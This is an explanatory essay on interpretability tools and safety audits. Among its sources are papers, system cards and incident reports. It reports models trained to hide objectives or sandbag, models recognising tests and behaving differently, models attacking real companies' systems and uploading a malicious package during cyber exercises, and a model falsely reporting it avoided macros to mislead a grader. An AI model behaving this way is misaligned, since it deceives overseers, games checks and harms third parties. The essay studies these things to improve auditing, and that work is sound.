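Probes therefore pass the critics' test when engineers need to screen a huge number of requests for something they can define in advance. They are also among the least mechanistic methods that use a model's internals, since engineers can train a probe without knowing how the model works.

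### What a probe's score leaves unexplained

If a probe gives a request a score of 0.97 for "cyberattack", the engineer knows to block it but not how the model interpreted it. Smith and colleagues suspect that a model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case their probe was adding up many related concepts. The probe that processes ten tokens at a time is slightly more informative because it identifies the highest-scoring passage. If it mistakenly blocked a security student's homework question, the student would learn which sentence triggered the block, but not why.

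In AxBench, the linear probe was among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering. So a direction that detects a concept well may work poorly for steering a model toward it. One possible reason is that a direction trained for detection may reflect more than the concept itself, a point Jørgensen and Hansen make when explaining their own choice of steering directions.

Suppose that the first number in an activation is the amount of medical content plus the formality of the text, and the second is formality alone. A medical text might give (4, 3) and a more formal legal text (4, 4). The first number is the same for both, so a good detector subtracts the second from it and gets 1 for the medical text and 0 for the legal one. Its direction is (1, −1). But medical content affects only the first number, so the direction for adding it is (1, 0). An engineer who steers with (1,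 −1) will make the text less formal as well. (The numbers are invented, and real activations have thousands of them.)

Barez and colleagues describe how studies between 2016 and 2019 used probes to catalogue a wide range of information in language models' activations, and they warn that researchers still need to consider carefully what the presence of that information implies. An engineer who screens requests needs to know very little about those implications. She needs a reliable alarm, and she can measure its reliability without understanding how it works. But she needs an explanation when the alarm starts to fail on a new kind of request and she has to work out what to change.

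### The agent that invented buttons

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studies a web agent, a language model that operates websites on a user's behalf. At each step, the agent received a list of the actions available on the page and had to choose one, but 32.6% of the 2,071 actions in the study were ones it had invented. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of CarMax, a car dealer, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't on the list. The "Shop" link would have been a suitable choice.

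The researchers trained linear probes on the agent's activations. At the end of the prompt, before the agent wrote anything, the best probe distinguished upcoming invented actions from valid ones with a score of 0.80, on the same scale as the detection scores in AxBench. They then used a probe's direction to steer the agent while it wrote its answer, which corrected up to 85% of the invented actions but turned 7% of the valid ones into invented ones. If those rates held for all 2,071 actions, the share of invented actions would fall from 32.6% to about 10%.

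They had much less success in finding out why the agent invents things. Strengthening some parts of the model and weakening others corrected at most 8.9% of the inventions. Amplifying one layer's MLP tenfold did cause invalid actions, but the agent then produced strings such as "VAR-1000000000" instead of the plausible search boxes it normally makes up. Changing that MLP can evidently break the agent, even though the MLP isn't the reason it usually fails.

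Activation patching showed that the list of actions affects the agent's choice, but not which property of the list causes its errors. Even this finding held for only some of the steps. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same page element before and could copy it from its own history. A ready-made SAE did not help either, because the features that differed most between valid and invented actions mostly had no clear connection to the problem.

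The steering was also sensitive to the prompt's format. Rewriting the list of actions as numbered lines, without changing the choices, made the probes much less accurate, and steering lost much of its effect. The direction had apparently captured something about the format as well as the tendency to invent. An engineer who relied on it would have to retrain and retest it whenever someone reformatted the prompt.

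The engineer could more easily catch every invented action with a few lines of ordinary code, because the paper defines an invented action as one that isn't on the list. The code would compare the agent's answer with the list and, if it isn't there, ask the agent to choose again. The paper's main results compare interventions on the model's internals only with one another, not with a check like this or with fine-tuning. The study therefore shows that steering can reduce the failure, but gives an engineer no reason to prefer it. However, the researchers chose the task to test how well the methods explain agents, and other failures have no such simple check. If an agent clicks a real button that is wrong for the task, for example, there may be no list to compare it with.

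### Finding concepts nobody has labelled

All of these tests start with a concept the engineer can already name, such as baseball or harmful intent. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025), a position paper, argues that this makes them the wrong tests for SAEs, which should be more valuable for discovering concepts nobody specified in advance, because training an SAE doesn't require a list of concepts. A probe can't do this, since someone has to decide what to label before training it. The paper maintains that the negative results all come from tasks that start with a known concept, such as steering and detection, and that recent successes come from discovery tasks.

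One use of this kind is to propose hypotheses about a collection of texts. Suppose a newspaper knows how many readers clicked on each of its thousands of headlines. A researcher can run the headlines through a model with an SAE, look for features that are more active on the popular ones, and label those features. She then checks on new headlines whether what the labels describe predicts clicks. The position paper suggests similar searches for unknown factors that predict patients' health or bias a model's decisions.

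The instability of SAEs matters less to a researcher looking for hypotheses than to an auditor. A second SAE might suggest different hypotheses, but the researcher tests each one on new data anyway, so a misleading feature wastes some of her time and a good one can still lead to a discovery. However, she can't conclude that there was nothing else to find.

DeepMind's own project provides some evidence for this view. Smith and colleagues had taken their harmful and harmless prompts from different collections, and the SAE features quickly revealed that the two sets differed in formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. A probe could have learned to detect brackets instead of harm. The researchers removed the differences before comparing the methods, so an SAE contributed to the linear probes' success in their experiment. They also list generating hypotheses about text, along with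 possible uses in auditing models, among the "signs of life" for SAEs.

But they think they could plausibly have found the formatting problem without an SAE, given more time. Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAEs to look for misleading patterns and poor-quality data, and got similar results with simple methods. For hypotheses about text, an obvious alternative is to show a language model two sets of headlines and ask how they differ. Discovery needs the same kind of comparison as detection, scored by the number of findings that are both true and previously unknown.

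An engineer can also use SAEs and methods trained on labels in turn, and Wu and colleagues expect the two to complement each other. In the hospital, the triage developer might not know what the patients with dangerously low ratings had in common. He could look for SAE features that are unusually active on their notes, find one that seems to concern dental problems, and confirm the pattern by counting cases in the records. Once he had named the concept, he could watch for it with a probe or a plain text search.

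## What do safety auditors learn from a model's internals?

The triage developer could check his suspicion about dental problems against the hospital's records. Safety auditors often have no such records, because they have to judge a language model before anyone has used it for real work. They can question it, put it in difficult situations and count how often it does something harmful. But a model can behave well in tests for reasons that no longer apply once people start using it, and its answers may not reveal this.

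### When good behaviour has an unknown cause

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a company's new model would destroy evidence of wrongdoing. She writes 100 fictional scenarios in which it could delete incriminating files, and it leaves the files alone every time. She would get this result if the model reliably avoids destroying evidence. She would also get it if the model recognised the scenarios as tests, in which case it could act differently inside a real company, or if training gave it an objective that it pursues only when no one seems to be checking.

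Barez and colleagues argue that standard behavioural safety measures aren't robust against deceptive models. They think it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough to make up for this weakness. The triage auditor has an easier job because her error rates come from real patients and her network can't detect when it is being tested.

### Planting an objective and looking for it

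To test how well an audit works, researchers need a model whose faults they already know, so they train one to have a particular fault and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting high scores from whatever grades its answers without doing what the graders wanted. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, according to a summary in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

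This is encouraging because the model had learned not to admit what the teams were looking for. But one model and four teams are too few to show which tools accounted for the result, and the same people can't repeat the test once they know the answer.

Some techniques in the experiment don't use activations. In one, the auditor makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The model learned to keep its secret when answering as an assistant, so it may reveal more when it writes as the user.

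Taylor and colleagues (2025) ran a similar game with models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. Auditors who could only send the models text and read the replies failed to identify them. This suggests that conversation alone isn't always enough and shows why an auditor might want access to activations, though it doesn't show that such access would have solved the problem.

### AuditBench

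To compare tools properly, Sheshadri and colleagues needed many models and an auditor who could start each audit afresh. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to play an invented assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one version favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

Each behaviour appears in four versions. The researchers planted it either with sample conversations that display it or with 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained the model not to reveal it, either with good examples of concealment alone or with those examples plus penalties for answers that revealed it.

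The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a language model counted the audit as a success if any of them was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 audits per tool. The table gives the overall results for some of the tools.

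| Tool added to ordinary chat | Reads or changes activations? | Successful audits |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | No | 53.2% |
| Completing an answer from a chosen opening, with a helper | No | 51.6% |
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

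The best tools didn't use activations. Methods that used activations helped most on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and their secrecy from good examples, where five such methods raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference when the behaviour came from sample conversations. On models trained with penalties for revealing the secret, they did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than ordinary chat.

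SAEs provided little benefit overall, but they helped in one case. Some of the models express scepticism about AI regulation when a user mentions specific legislation. For one of these models, the agent found the behaviour in only 1 of 16 audits by chatting. With an SAE, it saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and found the bias in 8 of 16. It found the bias in 14 audits with an activation verbaliser, which describes activations in ordinary sentences, and in 15 with each of two tools that don't use activations.

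The agent also failed to act on good evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing code that works only for the test cases. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, which was a strong clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty caused a worse problem, because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time investigating them.

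These scores therefore measure the auditor's skill as well as the tool. The three winning techniques did no better than ordinary chat when the agent had to write its own prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues say that this kind of help may matter less as agents become more capable. They also warn that this kind of narrow training leaves traces in a model's activations that may be unusually easy to find. A fault that developed gradually during ordinary training could be harder to detect. Auditors today have good reason to start with varied prompts and follow up with internal methods.

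### Suppressing the signs of a test

When Anthropic prepared to release Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it could not be sure why the model behaved well in tests. During training, the model had increasingly written that it was being tested, and models that write this rarely go on to do anything harmful. Researchers can ignore the runs in which a model mentions the test, but a model might also recognise a test without mentioning it. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how Anthropic looked for this unstated recognition in the model's activations.

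The auditors first trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a middle layer of the model and used it to compare an early version of the model with the final one. On scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct, several of the features that had grown stronger were related to fake or fictional content. This was suggestive, but a feature can grow stronger without affecting what the model does.

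The researchers suppressed ten SAE features and four other directions, one at a time, to test whether each had an effect. They made each of the four other directions by subtracting the activation for one short text from the activation for another. For example, they subtracted the activation for a sentence introducing a real scenario from the activation for a sentence introducing a fictional one.

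In suppression, the reverse of steering, the researchers subtracted a multiple of the direction from the activation at every token and measured the model's behaviour again. If this multiple, called the strength, is too small, nothing changes, and if it is too large, the model produces nonsense. The table shows how often the model took a misaligned action, one that goes against its developers' intentions, such as deleting evidence.

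| Test | Model wrote that it was in a test | Misaligned actions, normal model | Highest rate with one direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented temptations | More than 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | A few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In one scenario, the model has a chance to delete files proving that a company has been sharing secrets with students. It normally refused, but when one direction in its activations was suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. Its normal answer hadn't mentioned a test, so the model may have recognised that it was being tested without writing that down.

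Interfering with a model can also make it behave badly simply by damaging it. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment on the 100 temptations with ten randomly chosen SAE features, and found no misaligned actions. This is a useful control for the SAE features, which they had set to the same strength, but less so for the four other directions, whose strengths varied. A direction might also mix recognition of tests with ethical behaviour. The researchers consider that unlikely but can't rule it out, and accept that suppression may have weakened the model's reasoning.

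They also studied an earlier version without changing its activations. In runs where this version didn't mention a test, the features' natural strength predicted misaligned behaviour slightly better than chance. Recognising tests therefore seems to explain some of the good behaviour, but probably not much of it.

The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the same 100 temptations and more than 40% of the sabotage tests. With only 100 prompts, 9% and 11% are too close to tell apart, but the sabotage results suggest that Sonnet 4.5 really had improved. The researchers had adjusted the strengths to get the largest effects they could without making the model incoherent, so the table shows close to the worst case among the directions they tried.

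The study concluded that Anthropic needed more realistic tests and recommended making studies of internals a standard part of safety checks before release. The finding changed Anthropic's confidence in its tests more than its opinion of Sonnet 4.5, which the company still judged very likely to be among the most trustworthy models anyone had released.

The best case so far for giving auditors access to activations is probably Anthropic's study of one of its own models. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, couldn't rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to recognising tests (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic could change the model's activations and estimate how large the effect was, without a complete account of the computation. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses the study as an example of simple steering working better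 than more complex methods.

The problem persists in Claude Sonnet 5, a later model. In a 2026 assessment, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations seem largely able to distinguish tests from real use, though this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

### Explaining real attacks

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that some of the company's models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were supposed to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic thought at the time that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation, as their chains of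 thought repeatedly stated.

In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment, added a fourth incident, and withdrew this explanation. Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

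Much of the evidence against the July explanation came from behaviour. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident without the preceding conversation, and the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly recognised evidence of a real system in only about 1% of its actions. The researchers also replayed the run from just before the model committed to uploading the package. With signs of a real system, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It still went ahead with the upload about 45% of the time, much as before. Only a plain statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

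Anthropic used an activation verbaliser and the T-lens to check whether Mythos 5's chain of thought matched its internals. The T-lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a particular word. Mythos 5 referred to its surroundings as simulated in 234 of its actions. In 44 of these (19%), the verbaliser's description indicated that something was real, although nothing in the nearby text did. The T-lens found signs of words such as "perhaps" slightly more often where the model called its surroundings simulated (11.6% of tokens) than in comparable text (8.2%).

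Anthropic treats this as only weak evidence that the chain of thought left out doubts. Verbalisers can invent things, and the T-lens scores single words. Interpreting the 19% also requires knowing how often the verbaliser describes things as real when a model is actually in a simulation. In one example, the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page and the verbaliser described a real one, but "real" might mean only that the page looked genuine.

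The evidence of rationalisation is similarly weak. Researchers interrupted the replayed run to ask Mythos 5 about its situation, and studied 2,430 answers in which it called its actions harmless and its surroundings simulated. The verbaliser repeatedly described rationalisation in 103 of them (4%). One description was "building a justification for continuing", but the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated, so the verbaliser may only have been describing that text.

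An internal research model provided a slightly better comparison. In 225 answers it indicated that it wouldn't attack real targets, but it continued with its task in 210 of them. The verbaliser gave a consistent sign of rationalisation in 10 of those 210, and the researchers found no reliable sign of it in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. But 10 answers are few, and most of the analysis of this model's reasoning found no evidence of hidden doubts.

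Anthropic revised its explanation to say that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had recklessly pursued the task despite possible harm. It also added tests, including a misconfigured exercise that could not be solved within the permitted systems. The replayed runs could have justified these changes without any activation tools. Anthropic says it trusts chains of thought and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, although relying on the chain of thought alone had led to its mistake in July. A model's written reasoning can also mislead an automated monitor. Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

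### Who can check the findings

Anthropic chose the tests, built the tools and interpreted the results in these studies of Claude. It has an interest in people trusting its models, although it did publish results that reflected badly on them. It also released the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can challenge its interpretation of what the model wrote, but they can't repeat the analysis of the activations because Anthropic doesn't release the model's weights. AuditBench is easier to check because its models, training data and auditing agent are public.

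An outside auditor can compute the activations of an open model such as Llama on her own computers. For a commercial model like Claude, she needs the developer's help to do this, and often she can only send prompts and read the answers. With prompts alone, she might be able to show that the model misbehaves, but she couldn't suppress its recognition that it is being tested and check whether it still behaves well.

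METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has more access than that. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* describes an initial eight-week investigation in which METR can read a wide range of transcripts and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October that METR's researchers would also have employee-level access to internal systems. If this includes activations and the tools for reading them, METR could test the verbaliser on real simulations and find out how much the 19% figure means.

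### Could internals expose a deceptive model?

Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, explains why he no longer accepts a common argument for hoping that interpretability would give auditors something more reliable than a series of clues. The argument is that a sophisticated deceptive model could tell auditors whatever they wanted to hear, but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes. Nanda thinks this argument rightly stresses the flaws of behavioural tests but assumes that interpretability doesn't have equally serious ones.

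Nanda's reasons are that the tools make errors, researchers have no known right answer to check their explanations against, and they can hardly prove that a model contains no deception. AuditBench provides known answers by planting behaviours in models, but an auditor examining a new commercial model has none.

In the discussion below the post, one reader suggested that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model wouldn't have to find the deception, because they could run only the part they understood. Another replied that existing explanations cover perhaps 20% to 50% of the tiny parts they describe. The exact strengths of SAE features might also carry information that their labels leave out, so the part researchers thought they understood could still contain the deception.

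Nanda's main claim is about highly reliable safeguards for superintelligent systems, by which he tentatively means safeguards with a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He doesn't expect behavioural tests to meet that standard either. He is unsure how far his argument will hold if AI systems start doing large amounts of research.

The obvious objection is that auditors still need some way to catch deceptive models, and an unreliable method may be better than none. Nanda agrees. He recommends interpretability as one layer of defence among several, because its mistakes may differ from those of behavioural tests. The benefit depends on how different they are:

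missed by both = missed by tests × share of those that the internal check also misses

Nobody knows the real percentages, but suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of deceptive models. If an internal check misses half of those, the two together miss 10%. But if the models that fool the tests also tend to fool the internal check, it might miss 90% of them, and the two together would miss 18%. By suppressing signs of a test, Anthropic got information that it couldn't have got from Sonnet 4.5's ordinary answers. A verbaliser that only paraphrases the chain of thought adds much less information.

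Another reader of Nanda's post pointed out that companies train their commercial models heavily to give friendly, reassuring answers, while researchers do less of this with the models they build for experiments. Activations might therefore be more informative, relative to answers, in commercial models than they were in AuditBench.

Another reader doubted that auditors could convince anyone else that a model was deceptive without behavioural evidence. This matters to an auditor who wants to stop a release, because the company will probably ask what the model did. She can use suspicious activations to decide which behaviour to test next, as the AuditBench agent did when features about AI governance led it to ask about regulation. If she finds no suspicious activations, she still can't rule out that her tools missed them.

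## Can models explain themselves in ordinary language?

Unlike an auditor, who can learn to work with activations, the emergency doctor has no time to study an attribution graph between patients. He could read two sentences and ask about anything he didn't understand. Language models write fluently about almost any subject, so researchers have tried to get explanations in words, either from the model itself or from a second model that reads its activations. These explanations can be clear and convincing but false about the network, as the triage vendor's sentence about pulse and blood pressure was.

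### The chain of thought

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought is the explanation most people are likely to see, since they can read it without access to the model's internals. Models that write out their steps also get more questions right, so readers may assume that the steps lead to the answer.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) reviews experiments that tested this assumption. Models often gave the same answer even when researchers cut the reasoning short or put errors into it. They also followed biased hints that researchers put in the prompt, without mentioning the hints in their reasoning.

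The results with hints are more worrying than those with missing steps, because a hint that changes the answer is part of its cause, and a reader who trusted the written reasoning wouldn't learn about it. When the answer stays the same without a step, that may only mean the model didn't need the step, as when someone writes out a sum they already know.

Researchers can find out whether a hint influenced a model's answer without asking the model. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. If the model got the last question wrong, they checked whether its answer changed without the misleading square. If the answer changed, the square had influenced the model.

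Newer models also leave out things that affect their answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number. It always gave one until they added a formula to its instructions that rewarded even numbers. Then it almost always gave an even number, and it never mentioned the reward. (The effect was fragile, and small changes to the prompt could alter it.)

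In another case, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros, which are shortcuts for longer code. It used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it hadn't. An activation verbaliser described the model as reasoning about how to mislead a grader, though the model's own text didn't mention this. Bazzani and Mossing report that Anthropic also found unmentioned reasoning about a grader while training Claude Opus 4.8. These cases are less certain than the even-numbers case because verbalisers also make mistakes.

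A chain of thought is still worth reading as a first clue, and someone should follow up any error or bad intention it contains. One that looks fine is much weaker evidence, as Anthropic learned when it accepted its models' written belief that the companies they were attacking were simulated.

### Asking the model about itself

The doctor might ask the model why it gave a particular answer. Its reply would tell him something new only if the model could observe its own processing, an ability known as introspection. People are unreliable at this. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking participants to explain their choice. Many participants didn't notice and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. The researchers could detect the error only because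 they had a record of the original choice. A later study found, however, that such explanations draw partly on the real decision.

Researchers can create a similar record for a language model by adding a concept's direction to its activations and asking the model what it notices. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite work by Lindsey in which models could sometimes name the added concept. This suggests that models have some ability to introspect, but it isn't reliable enough for a doctor who has to depend on one particular answer.

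Models also hold information that they don't report when someone asks. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess the native language of people who had written essays in English, the age group of bloggers, and the historical period of book excerpts. With almost every wording of the question, the model did better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. The much more capable Opus 4.8 did far better than Qwen from the text alone, so this gap may be smaller in larger models.

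Even a correct answer may not come from introspection. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a model answering a follow-up question can reread the conversation and work out something it hadn't considered at the time. It might also lie. Šekrst and Geld add that models learn how to talk about themselves during training, so a phrase like "I wasn't sure" may be a habit of speech rather than a report of actual uncertainty.

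### Putting questions to an activation

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. This avoids relying on the honesty of the model under study. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give the oracle a prompt with a question, such as whether a review is positive, and a few placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, they add one activation from the other model to the running list of numbers at each placeholder:

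h′ = h + ‖h‖ × (v / ‖v‖)

In this formula, h is the oracle's own list of numbers, v is the activation to be explained, and ‖ ‖ stands for the length of a list. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. If v is (0, 2), the formula stretches it to the same length, (0, 5), and adds it to h, giving (3, 9). The scaling lets the oracle handle activations of very different sizes.

The researchers trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds of task:

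- answering questions about a model's instructions, for instance what tone it had to adopt
- answering yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement in it is true
- predicting up to 20 tokens that came before or after the passage behind the activations

The prediction task needs no labels, so researchers can make as many examples as they like from ordinary text. For a model with eight billion weights, training took ten hours on one high-end chip.

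They then tested the oracles on models with hidden knowledge or behavior. In one test, a model had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used internals. On models that followed hidden coded instructions, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. In another test, they gave the oracle the difference between a model's activations on the same innocent prompt before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and asked what had changed. On three of the four tasks, the best oracles matched or beat every other method, including methods that used only text.

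This is impressive for a tool that was never trained on activations from fine-tuned models, but the oracle named the secret word only 21% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues also wrote two versions of the question for each secret-keeping test and used a separate set of prompts to choose the better one. An auditor with a new model couldn't choose this way because she wouldn't know the correct answers.

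When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simply rewording the questions raised or lowered the scores by about 10%. The oracles also confidently invented answers. In a test about bypassing electronic locks, one attributed the model's answer to the need for memorable brand names. The researchers suspect that their simple training made both problems worse. But any question gives an oracle a cue, so if it is asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian, it could give a plausible answer without getting it from the activation.

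### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

A natural language autoencoder needs no question, so it can bring up things that nobody thought to ask about. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two copies of the model they want to study. One copy is the activation verbaliser, which receives a single activation and writes a description of it in four or five short passages. The other is the reconstructor, which reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. The design resembles an SAE, with English sentences in place of the list of feature strengths. Training tries to make this loss small:

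loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

This is the squared rebuilding error, as in the first term of an SAE's loss, averaged over many activations. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbaliser learns by trial and error. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to smaller errors more likely.

The loss does not require readable English. When the researchers started with plain copies of the model, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, because it had never received an activation in place of a word. So they first trained both copies on summaries from another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which had read passages and guessed what a language model would be "thinking" at the point where each one stopped. A penalty later kept the verbaliser from drifting too far from the style of these summaries.

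To report how well the rebuilding works, the researchers use the fraction of variance explained:

fraction explained = 1 − (average squared error / error from always guessing the average activation)

A score of 1 means perfect rebuilding, and 0 means no better than ignoring the description. Scores were about 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage of training and 0.6 to 0.8 for the finished autoencoders.

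The descriptions have already led developers to a fault. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The researchers suspected bad training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. Developers can act on that finding whether or not every sentence of the descriptions was true.

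### How a false sentence can score well

Suppose the triage network were a language model with its own autoencoder, and that its activation after reading "aching jaw" was (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that the network treats the pain as a dental problem. The table gives three possible descriptions, with invented numbers for the reconstructor's output for each.

| Description | True? | Rebuilt activation | Loss |
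|---|---|---|---|
| "Jaw pain, which the model puts down to a bad tooth" | Yes | (0.6, 0.7) | 0.01 |
| "Jaw pain, which the model puts down to a heart attack" | No | (0.5, 0.8) | 0.01 |
| "A patient's symptoms" | Yes | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.08 |

For the false description, the loss is (0.6 − 0.5)² + (0.8 − 0.8)² = 0.01, the same as for the true one. The words "jaw pain" supply most of the information needed for the reconstruction, and the rest of the description adds little to the loss as long as it moves the result only slightly. The vague but true description has a higher loss, so training would favour the false one over it, even though the false one could seriously mislead the doctor and the vague one couldn't.

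This is Šekrst and Geld's main argument against treating such descriptions as explanations. They distinguish the part of a description that identifies an activation from the part that describes what the activation does. The rebuilding score rewards identification, so a description can score well even if it is wrong about what the activation does. By contrast, researchers tested what an activation does when they replaced "Texas" with "California" inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answered "Sacramento", but a different answer could have shown that their explanation was wrong.

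*How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that an autoencoder can score well even when nearly all its claims about the text are false. In an experiment on a small Qwen model, researchers had Claude write false statements about each passage for the first stage of training. After full training, the autoencoder explained 0.68 of the variance, although 99.3% of its claims about the text were false. One that had started with Claude's honest guesses explained 0.70.

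Claude had nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, even when everything else was false, and that word may have been enough. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each description, which concerns the last token, reached 0.67. The honest version wasn't very truthful either, since its share of accurate claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during the second stage of training. The model was small and the training data limited, so these rates shouldn't be applied to Claude.

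### How much of a description to believe

Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 did better. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64% of its claims about a text's theme were accurate, but only 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about details. Given a passage on Korean history, for example, it named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Yet it was slightly worse than the small Qwen autoencoder at rebuilding activations, which is another reason not to treat the rebuilding score as a measure of truth.

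Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the descriptions for themes, give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, and check important findings by other methods. In one check, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout a description of Opus 4.6 planning a rhyme. They then rebuilt the activation from each version and steered the model with the difference between the two. The model changed its rhyme as they expected about half the time.

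They also found that deleting a true claim usually harmed the rebuilding more than deleting a false one. This suggests that the rebuilding depends partly on whether the claims are true, but the effect was noisy, and they tested only claims about the text. The reader usually has the text already and wants to know what the model was doing with it. Nobody has measured how often the descriptions are right about that.

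In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested claims in the descriptions from a published autoencoder for a Qwen model by changing one claim at a time and rebuilding the activation. Only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims made a detectable difference. The real share is probably higher, because the test misses many claims that matter, but the reconstruction score seems to depend mostly on the general subject. In a separate experiment with artificial stories, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, in which false wording carried information that only the verbaliser's own reconstructor could use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in their autoencoders, which still worked well when the descriptions were paraphrased or translated into French.

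Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) provide more favourable evidence in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They combined activations for single words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and had a verbaliser describe the result. When they took the activations at the words themselves, 80% to 87% of the descriptions named the expected fourth word, here "queen", and the descriptions hardly ever mentioned the subtracted word. The verbaliser can't have copied "queen" from a text, so it was evidently responding to the combined activations. This is good evidence of what Šekrst and Geld call identification.

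Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made their test prompts more realistic and found that the descriptions mentioned a test less often. In the strongest part of their argument, Šekrst and Geld reply that the activation might represent an artificial style of writing rather than a hidden belief about being tested, and that the descriptions would change in the same way if it did. An auditor who reads "the model suspects a test" has learned that something in the activations differs between tests and real use, but she still needs an experiment to find out whether that difference affects the model's behaviour.

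### Longer training and possible repairs

Bazzani and Mossing found that more training makes the descriptions more useful only up to a point. They trained autoencoders for Qwen3-8B for 500 rounds and tested them repeatedly on tasks resembling an audit and on some simpler ones. Every score rose sharply in the first 100 rounds. After that, some continued to rise, but the descriptions became less useful for identifying the period of a book or the method behind a mathematical answer, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbaliser may have replaced information useful to an auditor with information more useful to the reconstructor.

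They tried several repairs:

- Giving the verbaliser activations from 28 layers instead of one helped with information that was clearer in earlier layers.
- A summary of activations from earlier in the text helped it identify a book's period.
- For the last 50 rounds, a language model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate. When the researchers did it throughout training, the descriptions became vague.
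- Averaging activations over a stretch of text made long transcripts cheaper to cover. This helped reveal invented facts that ran over many tokens, but it hid a secret word that was clear at only a few.

A verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

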